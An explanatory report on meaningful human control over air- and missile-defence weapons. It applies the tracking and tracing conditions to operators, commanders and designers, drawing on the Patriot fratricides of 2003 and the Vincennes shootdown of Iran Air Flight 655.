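# Meaningful Human Control and the Operators of Time-Critical Weapons: The Tracking and Tracing Conditions

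## Weapon operators and the idea of meaningful human control

An engagement operator is the person at a weapon's console who authorises, supervises or can stop its attack on a particular target. Operators have the least time in air and missile defence, where time-critical weapons must fire within seconds or a few minutes of detecting a threat to be of any use. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire without a person pressing a button for each target, and noted that militaries had used them for decades without much controversy.

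Meaningful human control is the kind of control people need over a system to be morally responsible for what it does. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and it won wide support well before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to human reasons. The second, tracing, is that what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The engagement operator seems the obvious candidate for that person, as the last human involved before a missile is launched, though how good a candidate depends greatly on what the operator actually does.

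### From detection to intercept

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes four parts that such weapons share: radars, a command module that processes the radar data, launchers, and the interceptors (missiles or shells) they fire. An engagement uses these parts in a fairly fixed order.

The radar detects an object, and the command module joins successive radar returns into a track, a moving point on the screen with a speed and a heading. The module then calculates where the object is going. Software classifies the track by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, largely from the way it moves. It also compares the track with the zones in which the unit may fire, which depend on the known flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft. On some systems, identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment also queries an aircraft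 electronically to establish whether it is friendly. The people at the console add reports from elsewhere, a sense of whether the track fits what is going on, and the rules of engagement (their standing orders on when to fire), all of which the software lacks.

If several threats appear at once, the command module ranks them by criteria that people set in advance and recommends an order of attack. The operator then authorises the shot, lets it go ahead, or stops it. The launcher releases the interceptor, which steers towards the target. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years around the US Army's Patriot missile system, notes in *Patriot Wars* that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. But as Patriot's PAC-3 missile nears the target, it switches on its own seeker and destroys by collision whatever the seeker finds.

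Operators of these weapons rarely work alone. A Patriot crew sits in an engagement control station with data links to other batteries and to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several stations. An officer at the battalion, called the tactical director, can give the batteries orders. An Air Force authority above the battalion can permit engagements. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew even their permission to fire in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) sets out a chain of command that runs from the platoon through battery, battalion and brigade to a headquarters for a whole theatre of war.

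Other people shape an engagement long before it begins and may be unaware of it as it happens. They draw the firing zones, write the classification software, review the weapon's legality and decide how many weeks of training the crew gets. This report uses "upstream agent" for anyone whose earlier decisions shaped an engagement, including commanders.

For most of a shift, the operators have no engagement to influence. An American general, in a message that Hawley quotes, described the crew's working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

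### Approving a shot and vetoing one

What the operator can do in that minute depends first on which of Patriot's two modes is in use. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. If a crew member is too distracted, confused or slow to act, Patriot therefore fires only in automatic mode.

According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and commanders would have tolerated almost any risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, and when the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War to defend against Iraq's Scuds, because engaging a ballistic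 missile is too fast and intricate for a person to direct step by step, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley criticizes the mode for being close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

Other weapons offer a similar choice. A 2026 paper by ARI, an American AI policy group, lists Patriot alongside Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, and Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without anyone firing each shot. Phalanx is the clearest case, because a missile within range of the gun leaves almost no time to deliberate.

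Governments have found it hard to describe this arrangement consistently. In June 2013 a British minister told Parliament that a limited number of defensive systems could run in automatic mode, and that a person was always involved in setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). In November 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, said that a human still had to authorise weapons release with defensive systems such as Phalanx (quoted in Bode and Watts). The two answers are consistent if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorising everything it then fires at, though that is a generous use of "authorise".

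Specialists usually describe a human as "in the loop" if the weapon waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if they supervise while the weapon proceeds, but sources apply these labels differently. ARI counts any weapon that stops for approval as having a human in the loop. Bode and Watts, adapting a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about a target or pick one from a list, and class a person who approves the computer's own choice as "on the loop". Their stricter usage has some merit. They argue that when a weapon works at machine speed, an operator whose approval is required has in practice only a moment to refuse, so the approval becomes a brief chance to veto. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode could be either in or on the loop, depending on how many seconds it has to decide.

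### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control." A month later Article 36, a British campaign organisation, replied that the promise was too vague to mean much. Its objection centred on a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence reasoned that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority, would be only a small technical step, and would be lawful if the software properly applied the laws of war. A person would still have set the parameters of the mission. If that counts as human control, the promise ruled out almost nothing, because people set some parameters for every weapon anyone has imagined.

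In *Killer Robots* (2013), the organisation Article 36 called for *meaningful* human control *over individual attacks* and named three requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

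In 2014, "meaningful human control" became a major theme at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using the phrase without saying whether the control was supposed to be over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. This omission matters for air defence. When a crew sets a Phalanx to automatic, they control the weapon in the sense that they can turn it on and off, but nobody on the ship takes a positive step to start any individual attack. Article 36 had seen this difficulty, noting that people defended ship-mounted anti-missile systems by pointing to the operator's understanding of the sensors and to limits on where and how long the sensors run. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those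 limits should be.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that having a person fire a weapon does not ensure meaningful human control, using an example they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro. Someone sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person knows nothing about the target or what the button does, so although a human fires every shot, Horowitz and Scharre call human control over the weapon "far from meaningful". Article 36 (2015) made the same point to the British government, arguing that control has to involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

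Horowitz and Scharre based their three components of meaningful control partly on a survey of how armed forces already use weapons. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, weapon and context to be sure they are acting lawfully. The third is that the weapon has been designed and tested, and the operator trained, so that the operator can control it effectively. This standard is deliberately modest. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a rival standard that demanded full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that no one who ever used a catapult could have met it. They count a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as in control, even though the pilot relies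 wholly on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide.

They count supervised air-defence systems too, because people set the rules, switch the system on and watch over it with a clear understanding of how it will behave. This is the weakest part of their case. In the same paper they cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of the failure they most want to prevent, in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human seems to be responsible. Hawley, who led the Army's human-factors inquiry into those incidents, is much less optimistic. American air-defence units had long worked under a requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and in his experience officials were content to call it satisfied when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Bode and Watts go further, judging the operator's role in specific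 targeting decisions to be essentially meaningless. They reached that verdict by studying weapons involved in disasters, which is not a fair sample of all engagements, so it probably overstates how bad the usual case is. Still, it seems safe to say that some operators are more like the pilot and others more like the person watching the bulb, and that the same operator can move from one to the other when the mode changes or time runs short.

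### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Two worries about responsibility run through this debate, and they pull in opposite directions.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although no one meets the conditions. Suppose an automated weapon destroys an airliner. The operator did not choose the target and could not have known it was an airliner, the commander had good reason to trust the weapon, and the designers built it to a specification that did not cover the circumstances. All of these excuses may be good. A law making one of these people answerable would not obviously help. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so holding someone responsible who lacked them may be unfair and may also fail in court.

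The opposite error is to blame a person for an automated system they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

The second Patriot shootdown of 2003, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18, suggests how this can happen. The tactical director at the battalion, meaning only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. The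 example is imperfect because the director's own order set off the launch, which is more than barely controlling the system. But the reprimand was for failing to intervene in the few moments that remained, when the director had the least control.

Judging whether this kind of blame is fair requires an account of what control a person must have to be blamed fairly.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow their account of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 theory is about ordinary human action, not weapons. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has prior causes. On their view, responsibility requires guidance control. The mechanism that produces an action, roughly the process by which the person arrived at it, must respond to reasons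 and must be the person's own.

Agoraphobia is an example of how the first requirement can fail. An agoraphobic sees someone in the street who needs help and could be rescued without serious risk. The agoraphobic knows this is a reason to go out but stays indoors because the fear does not respond to reasons. The test concerns what the same process would do if the reasons were different, not whether the person was free at that moment to bring about another outcome.

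Psychological manipulation is an example of the second failing. A man might sign over his savings to a sect that has spent months isolating and indoctrinating him. He may weigh the decision with some care, and he would have acted differently if the sect's leaders had wanted something else. His conduct therefore responds to reasons, but they are the leaders' reasons rather than his own. Fischer and Ravizza say that for a mechanism to be one's own, one must have taken responsibility for it. This means believing, on appropriate evidence, that one's choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to one because of those effects. Taking responsibility need not involve much deliberation over the particular case. Someone who knowingly settles a serious matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

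To extend guidance control to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on a strand of cognitive science that treats tools and surroundings as parts of human thinking. They propose to regard the person and the machine together as one decision-making mechanism, however much software and hardware separates the person from the final effect. Of guidance control's two requirements, responsiveness to reasons becomes their tracking condition, which applies to the whole assembly of radar, software, crew and command, and ownership becomes their tracing condition.

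Once the mechanism is widened, an operator who is present and presses the button may still not be in control if they could not take in what was happening or understand what the weapon could do. On this view, someone far away who acted days or years earlier can also own what the mechanism does, so control need not rest with the person closest to the launch. The coin-tosser owns the toss because they know what a coin is and chose to rely on one. An engagement operator relies on a classification that someone else's software produced, in a mode that someone else may have ordered, under rules from higher up. Does the operator ever satisfy the tracing condition, or does only someone further up, such as a commander, planner or designer? If only someone further up does, what can the operator fairly be blamed for?

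## The tracking condition: does the weapon respond to human reasons?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The name is unrelated to radar tracks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to distinguish knowing something from merely being right about it.

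### Nozick's conditionals

They explain it with a tennis match. Someone watching a Wimbledon final leaves to make coffee, comes back to find Federer serving for the match against Nadal, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable, but few people would call it knowledge.

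For someone to know that a thing is so, it must be so and they must believe it. Nozick adds two conditionals. If it were not so, they would not believe it; and if it were so, they would. The viewer fails because they would have believed in Federer's victory even if Nadal had come back to win. For a weapon whose crew keep to one method of identifying aircraft, the conditionals become:

- If the target were not hostile, the system would not treat it as hostile.
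- If the target were hostile, the system would treat it as hostile.

The tracking condition concerns what a weapon would do in circumstances that may never arise, so a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. A battery that has fired ten times, always at enemy missiles, may never have had an airliner come near it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do it very well. It was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Air defence software could similarly label anything flying in low from the east as hostile, in a war where only the enemy had so far done that. It would make no mistakes until a damaged friendly aircraft returned by the same route.

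No real classifier satisfies either conditional every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that designers may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They don't propose a threshold, but they do say that the requirement varies with the setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond better to signs of distress than one in a shop. The lack of a threshold is a serious problem in air defence because the two conditionals compete. If the software needs less evidence to classify a track as hostile, it identifies more attackers but also misclassifies more friendly aircraft. Someone has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other, usually long before the operator sits down at the console.

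### Responding to facts and to people

The tracking condition requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people by acting on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine an attack that depends on whether children are present. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the information that reaches the commander should change, and if the commander's reasons then change, so should the weapon's behaviour. A system can meet either requirement and still fail the other. A radar may show clearly that a track is an airliner while the order to hold fire reaches the launcher too late, or a launcher may carry out every order instantly while the screen shows the wrong aircraft.

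They also describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. They think this attack satisfies the tracking condition. The weapon does not respond to many things that matter morally, but it does respond to the commander's own wrong reasons and to the battlefield features the commander wants it to respond to. They call this an unlawful but deliberate attack for which the commander is clearly culpable. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control even when it is used to do something terrible.

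This is a sensible verdict on the commander, but it is hard to reconcile with a condition about relevant *moral* reasons, since few moral reasons are more relevant than the lives of civilians. Whether this is a serious problem depends on whose reasons the condition refers to and on what a reason is.

### Proximal and distal reasons

The original definition requires only that the reasons be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it does not always respond to its operator, as long as it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a designer or a legislator. So a weapon could satisfy the tracking condition even if its operator's thoughts have no effect on what it does.

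*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what the system does. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's intention to brake now, are simple and close to the act. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely or the aims behind a traffic law, are more complex and influence the act less directly. Several reasons can explain the same movement, as when a car turns right because the driver wants to leave the highway in order to get home. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons, and governments the most distal ones. Closeness is relative, so a rover on Mars that turns 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer it is still responding to a proximal reason.

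Their paper is about cars that switch between manual and automatic driving, and its main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had missed. If only the driver's proximal reasons count, the car was under control, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also intended to arrive alive. Once the driver had stopped paying attention and the warnings had no effect, the car had no way to respond to that intention, such as slowing down and pulling over.

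An air-defence weapon can fail in the opposite direction, by following a standing rule without responding to a judgement about one target. Suppose a commander orders a battery, in automatic mode, to engage anything that enters a certain zone, heads for the base and does not answer IFF. One evening a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder flies home through the zone. The operator has just heard its pilot on the radio and is sure it is friendly. One can find out whose reasons the weapon tracks by varying them one at a time. The battery would not fire if the commander had drawn a smaller zone that excluded the helicopter's route, but changing the operator's belief about the helicopter would make no difference. Unless the operator can stop the engagement in time, the weapon is tracking the commander's rule and not the operator's judgement.

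The weapon is not tracking the commander's purpose either. The commander made the rule to protect the base without hitting friendly aircraft. The rule and the purpose usually call for the same action, but when they differ, only the operator is placed to notice. Leaving the operator out therefore also makes the weapon less responsive to the commander's more distal reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that complex reasons affect a system's behaviour only through more proximal ones. That seems right for a car with an attentive driver, but automatic mode poses a difficulty for the claim, because the software can apply the commander's rule and fire without anyone forming an intention about the particular aircraft.

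### Motivating and normative reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons rather than motivating ones, at both the proximal and the distal end of the scale, and that people who put the condition in terms of intentions and plans require weapons and cars to track the wrong thing. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and on one influential view it consists of a belief and a desire. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they think it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but no normative reason if the sky stays clear.

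Philosophers developed guidance-control theories of responsibility partly to explain why an addict may not be responsible for taking a drug. The addict has a motivating reason, a desire for a high and a belief that the drug will provide it, but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, addicts would have it. In an account of weapons that relies on guidance control for its plausibility, control should therefore depend on whether the weapon responds to the facts that count for and against firing, whatever the crew believe about them.

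This seems correct, and it matters a great deal for air defence, where a crew can be honestly wrong about what they are shooting at. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack can still have guidance control, even though the weapon does not respond to the civilians. Guidance control requires a capacity to respond to good reasons, and people with that capacity often behave badly. As Veluwenkamp summarises Fischer and Ravizza, the mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on some of them in some circumstances. The commander is part of the mechanism, knew what the weapon could not do, and could have left it switched off. Together, the commander and the weapon are therefore capable of responding to the right reasons, even when they fail to. This conclusion might well be different if the commander had sincerely believed that the weapon could recognise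 civilians.

Veluwenkamp then argues that the tracking condition cannot identify who is responsible if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, as some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold. Supporters want the condition to help establish responsibility, on the principle that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control of it. But an agent-neutral reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position to act. If an aircraft is full of passengers, the operator, the commander and the designer all have the same reason to keep missiles away from it, so a weapon that responds to this fact is not responding to any one of them in particular.

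Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could reject agent-neutral reasons, which would make their account incompatible with some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, and give up the support that guidance control lends their account. Or they could stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and rely on the tracing condition instead. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option.

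Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people have many of their reasons because of the roles they occupy. Their example is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The leader has a reason to make time for certain students because she is their supervisor. Even if anybody could recognise the underlying consideration, it enters the agent's instructions as hers, so the tracking condition can point to her. They concede that this restricts the account to cases in which someone occupies such a role.

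Armed forces have many defined roles, so the reply ought to suit them, and it does handle some reasons well. If the battery commander's job is to keep the firing zones up to date, the reasons for doing so belong to the commander in a way they don't belong to the operator. But the most important reason in any engagement is that the aircraft is, or is not, an enemy. That reason bears on everyone from the operator to the headquarters for the whole theatre, and each has a role that makes it theirs, so the test does little to identify who is responsible. For weapons, Veluwenkamp's third option looks best. The tracking condition then tests whether the weapon is under human control at all, and the tracing condition is used to find the responsible person.

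### An invented battery

Some made-up numbers help show what the missing threshold would have to measure. A battery follows 200 tracks, of which 190 are friendly (including civilian aircraft) and 10 are hostile. Its software labels 98% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the friendly ones "hostile". Then the IFF equipment degrades, perhaps because of jamming, and the software begins to label 10% of the friendly tracks "hostile". The table gives the average results.

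| | IFF working | IFF degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks labelled "hostile" | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Friendly tracks labelled "hostile" | 1.9 | 19 |
| All "hostile" labels | 11.7 | 28.8 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong | about 16% | about 66% |

With IFF working, the software comes close to satisfying both of Nozick's conditionals, since it treats 99% of friendly tracks and 98% of hostile ones correctly. Yet about one in six of its "hostile" labels is wrong, because friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones 19 to 1. If only 2 of the 200 tracks were hostile, about half of its "hostile" labels would be wrong.

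Once IFF degrades, the software labels about 90% of all tracks correctly, but about two-thirds of its "hostile" labels are wrong. Any threshold for the tracking condition would therefore have to specify which figure it applies to. The operator, who sees a label and must decide whether to fire, needs to know the share of "hostile" labels that are correct. That share depends on what is flying nearby as well as on the software, whereas the share of friendly aircraft labeled correctly is a property of the software.

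Suppose the operator has a check that identifies any aircraft correctly but takes 30 seconds, and the missile must launch within 20 seconds of the label appearing. The operator cannot finish the check in time. Approving every "hostile" label while IFF is degraded would destroy nearly all 10 attackers but also 19 friendly aircraft, while refusing every label would spare the friendly aircraft but let all 10 attackers through. With ten more seconds per track, the operator could stop the 9.8 correctly labelled attackers without hitting any friendly aircraft.

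The operator's reasons about a particular aircraft cannot change the outcome within the 20 seconds, because the operator has not yet found out what those reasons are. The operator could still adopt a general policy, such as refusing every shot while IFF is down. That would change the outcome a great deal, but it is more like a commander's standing rule than a judgement about a target, and the rules of engagement may not allow it. The commander can impose the same policy, redraw the zone or change the mode. A planner might have gained the missing ten seconds by placing the radar further forward, and a designer might have made the check faster. The reasons of the commander, planner and designer can affect what happens to the aircraft if they act on them before it appears.

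Baum and colleagues recommend a similar shift for AI agents that work too fast for anyone to approve each step. People would set the agent's purposes and limits in advance, with triggers that hand a decision back to a human in doubtful cases. This battery could have such a trigger for degraded IFF, but the operator would still not have the ten seconds to make the decision.

### Iran Air Flight 655

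On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Persian Gulf. Investigators recovered the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what it had recorded with what the crew believed.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system detected the plane at 47 nautical miles. Two missiles hit it about seven minutes later, 8 nautical miles from the ship. The captain had known of a possible threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

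| | What Aegis recorded | What key members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Only code 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use and military aircraft can use too | Also code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

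The false IFF reading arose because the device that displayed IFF replies did not automatically follow an aircraft selected on the console. The sailor supervising identification selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the device kept receiving replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. According to the inquiry, a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule and reported that no airliner was due, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was late.

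The reports of the aircraft's height were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began announcing over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The inquiry suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. It also said he might have misread the display, or read out distances that others took for heights. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores whether a mix-up between track numbers contributed, since the airliner's number changed during its approach. The 7,800 feet that one supervisor remembered was the airliner's true height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

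The radar and the computer responded to the facts, but those facts did not reach the captain. Captain Rogers was watching large screens that could not display live altitude, and his own screen was set to show the gunboats. He relied on his air-warfare officer for the air picture. That officer passed on the report of a descent without checking the readout on his own console. The US Department of Defense inquiry judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that a captain relying on its data alone might not have fired. But the tracking condition covers people and displays as well as sensors, and the ship as a whole failed it because it treated a non-hostile target as hostile.

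Other people recognised before the Vincennes fired that the aircraft might be civilian or posed no threat, but this did not change what the ship did. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight and telling a superior, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged from the track that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship.

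The ship responded very well to Rogers's motivating reasons. He believed that an F-14 was attacking and wanted to protect his crew, and when he turned the firing key, the missiles launched. He also took care over the evidence, holding off from his plan to fire at 20 nautical miles because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. If the tracking condition concerned motivating reasons, this engagement would come close to satisfying it, which is a strong argument for Veluwenkamp's reading.

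The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether an accurate report of the airliner's height would have saved it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first told the public the crew's version, that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. By the time of his review, Crowe accepted that it had been climbing, but he doubted that this fact alone would have been decisive. Rogers was in a gun battle and had very little time. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship, gave off no revealing emissions and did not answer warnings. Even without the F-14 report, Crowe wrote,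 the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe offered this as a defence of Rogers, and it is quite a good one, but it is a more serious problem for the tracking condition than the false reports are. An ordinary airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai that morning could easily have matched the whole description. Even the silence meant little, because the inquiry thought that the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency and, according to a case study from the US Naval Institute, only one warning, sent by the Sides 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that he could not have thought it was for another aircraft. If Crowe was right, the practice of assuming hostility could have destroyed Flight 655 without any misreading by the crew, because it gave a harmless aircraft almost no way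 to show that it was harmless. Crist's view implies instead that a glance at a readout might have been enough to save the aircraft. Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many, which does not settle which of them was right.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, made recommendations that would have addressed both problems. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe supported the idea. He also proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume aircraft flying to or from Iran harmless only if they crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet, with separate arrangements for small aircraft and helicopters. Flight 655's assigned altitude was 14,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposal on the grounds that international civil aviation channels were already dealing with the matter.

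## The tracing condition: what must someone understand?

The petty officer who announced that Flight 655 was descending strongly influenced what the Vincennes did, without knowing that he was misleading his captain. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* raises the same problem about pedestrians at a zebra crossing. People can influence an automated system without realising it or knowing what to do if it goes wrong. The tracking condition does not exclude them, since the system does respond to them. The tracing condition adds that somebody involved must be fit to control the system, which means that they know what it does and are aware of their own role in it.

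### The condition and its logical form

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to meet both parts of the condition. For the knowledge part, this person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it. For the moral-awareness part, they must understand, or be in a position to understand, that other people may have "legitimate moral reactions" toward them, such as blame, given their role and what the system does.

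Let K(x) mean that x meets the knowledge part and M(x) that x meets the moral-awareness part, where x can be anyone involved in the weapon's design or use. The tracing condition is then:

∃x (K(x) ∧ M(x))

In words, there is someone who meets both parts. It is easy to confuse this with a weaker claim:

∃x K(x) ∧ ∃y M(y)

The weaker claim is that someone meets the knowledge part and someone, possibly a different person, meets the moral-awareness part. This is true of every weapon that satisfies the tracing condition, but also of some that do not. Suppose a programmer knows exactly how the classification software fails but regards its use as the army's business, while the commander accepts full responsibility for software that he or she overrates. The weaker claim is true of this weapon, but the weapon does not satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss almost the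 same example and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. When they restate the condition, they say that one person must meet both parts "at the same time". Whether the condition should require this is a separate question.

The word "legitimate" makes the moral-awareness part harder to apply. An operator can understand that others might fairly hold him or her responsible only if that is true, however guilty the operator feels. So to decide whether someone meets this part, we already need some idea of whether others could fairly hold them responsible, which is one of the things the condition is supposed to help decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person's place in a recognised system of duties helps to make them a fair target of blame. A commander's duties are fairly clear before anything happens, so this is not much of a problem for commanders. It is more of a problem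 for an operator whose only written duty is to "monitor" a weapon in automatic mode.

### A test of the whole system

The tracing condition requires only one qualified person, so a single commander can satisfy it. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) write in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* that the conditions depend on capacities of the system as a whole, not on whether a particular person performs particular tasks. A weapon can therefore meet the condition because of its commander, even if the operator understands nothing about the weapon. Meeting the condition does not show that the operator understood the weapon or could fairly be blamed for what it did.

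Some writers argue that people pay too much attention to the operator. In a scenario from the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, a drone asks its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone attacks with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control. The article calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the developers, the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon's use. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, similarly criticises legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's 2022 framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is the only human it includes.

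They are right about how to judge a weapon. But when an army reprimands someone after a mistaken engagement, it is often the person at the console, so we still need to ask whether the operator meets the condition. The natural test is to put the operator in place of x and see whether both parts hold. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) supports this use of the condition. According to the paper, people who meet the condition are, to the extent that they do, suitable to act as controllers and to bear responsibility for what the system does. How much responsibility they bear, and of what kind, is beyond the scope of the theory, according to the same paper. Meeting both parts therefore makes an operator a candidate for blame, but does not settle whether the operator deserves any.

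The zebra-crossing paper concludes that designers should ensure that a system never responds to people who don't meet the tracing requirements. This might be sensible for pedestrians, but in an air-defence battery it would mean disconnecting any operator who did not understand the weapon well enough, including one who has just heard a friendly pilot on the radio and wants to stop the shot. It seems better to train that operator, or to let unqualified people stop an engagement but not start one.

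### Three ideas with one name

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine three ideas in the tracing condition, and the operator's position differs a good deal among them.

The name comes from the standard example of a drunk driver. Someone who causes a crash while very drunk may be incapable of responsible action at that moment, but is still responsible for the crash because the responsibility traces back to an earlier choice to drink, knowing that driving would follow and could end in an accident. The philosopher Manuel Vargas, whom they quote, says that nearly everyone in the debate about free will relies on this idea. It concerns one person at two times. The equivalent at a battery would be an operator who skips the briefing on IFF failures and a week later approves a shot at a friendly aircraft because of such a failure. "I did not know" would be true but a weak excuse. It would be a much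 stronger excuse if nobody had offered a briefing, because the operator would then have made no earlier choice for the responsibility to trace back to.

The condition's wording comes from Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, which does not depend on an earlier lapse. An operator who has done everything right may own the combined mechanism of crew and weapon, because they know how it works and accept that they must answer for it.

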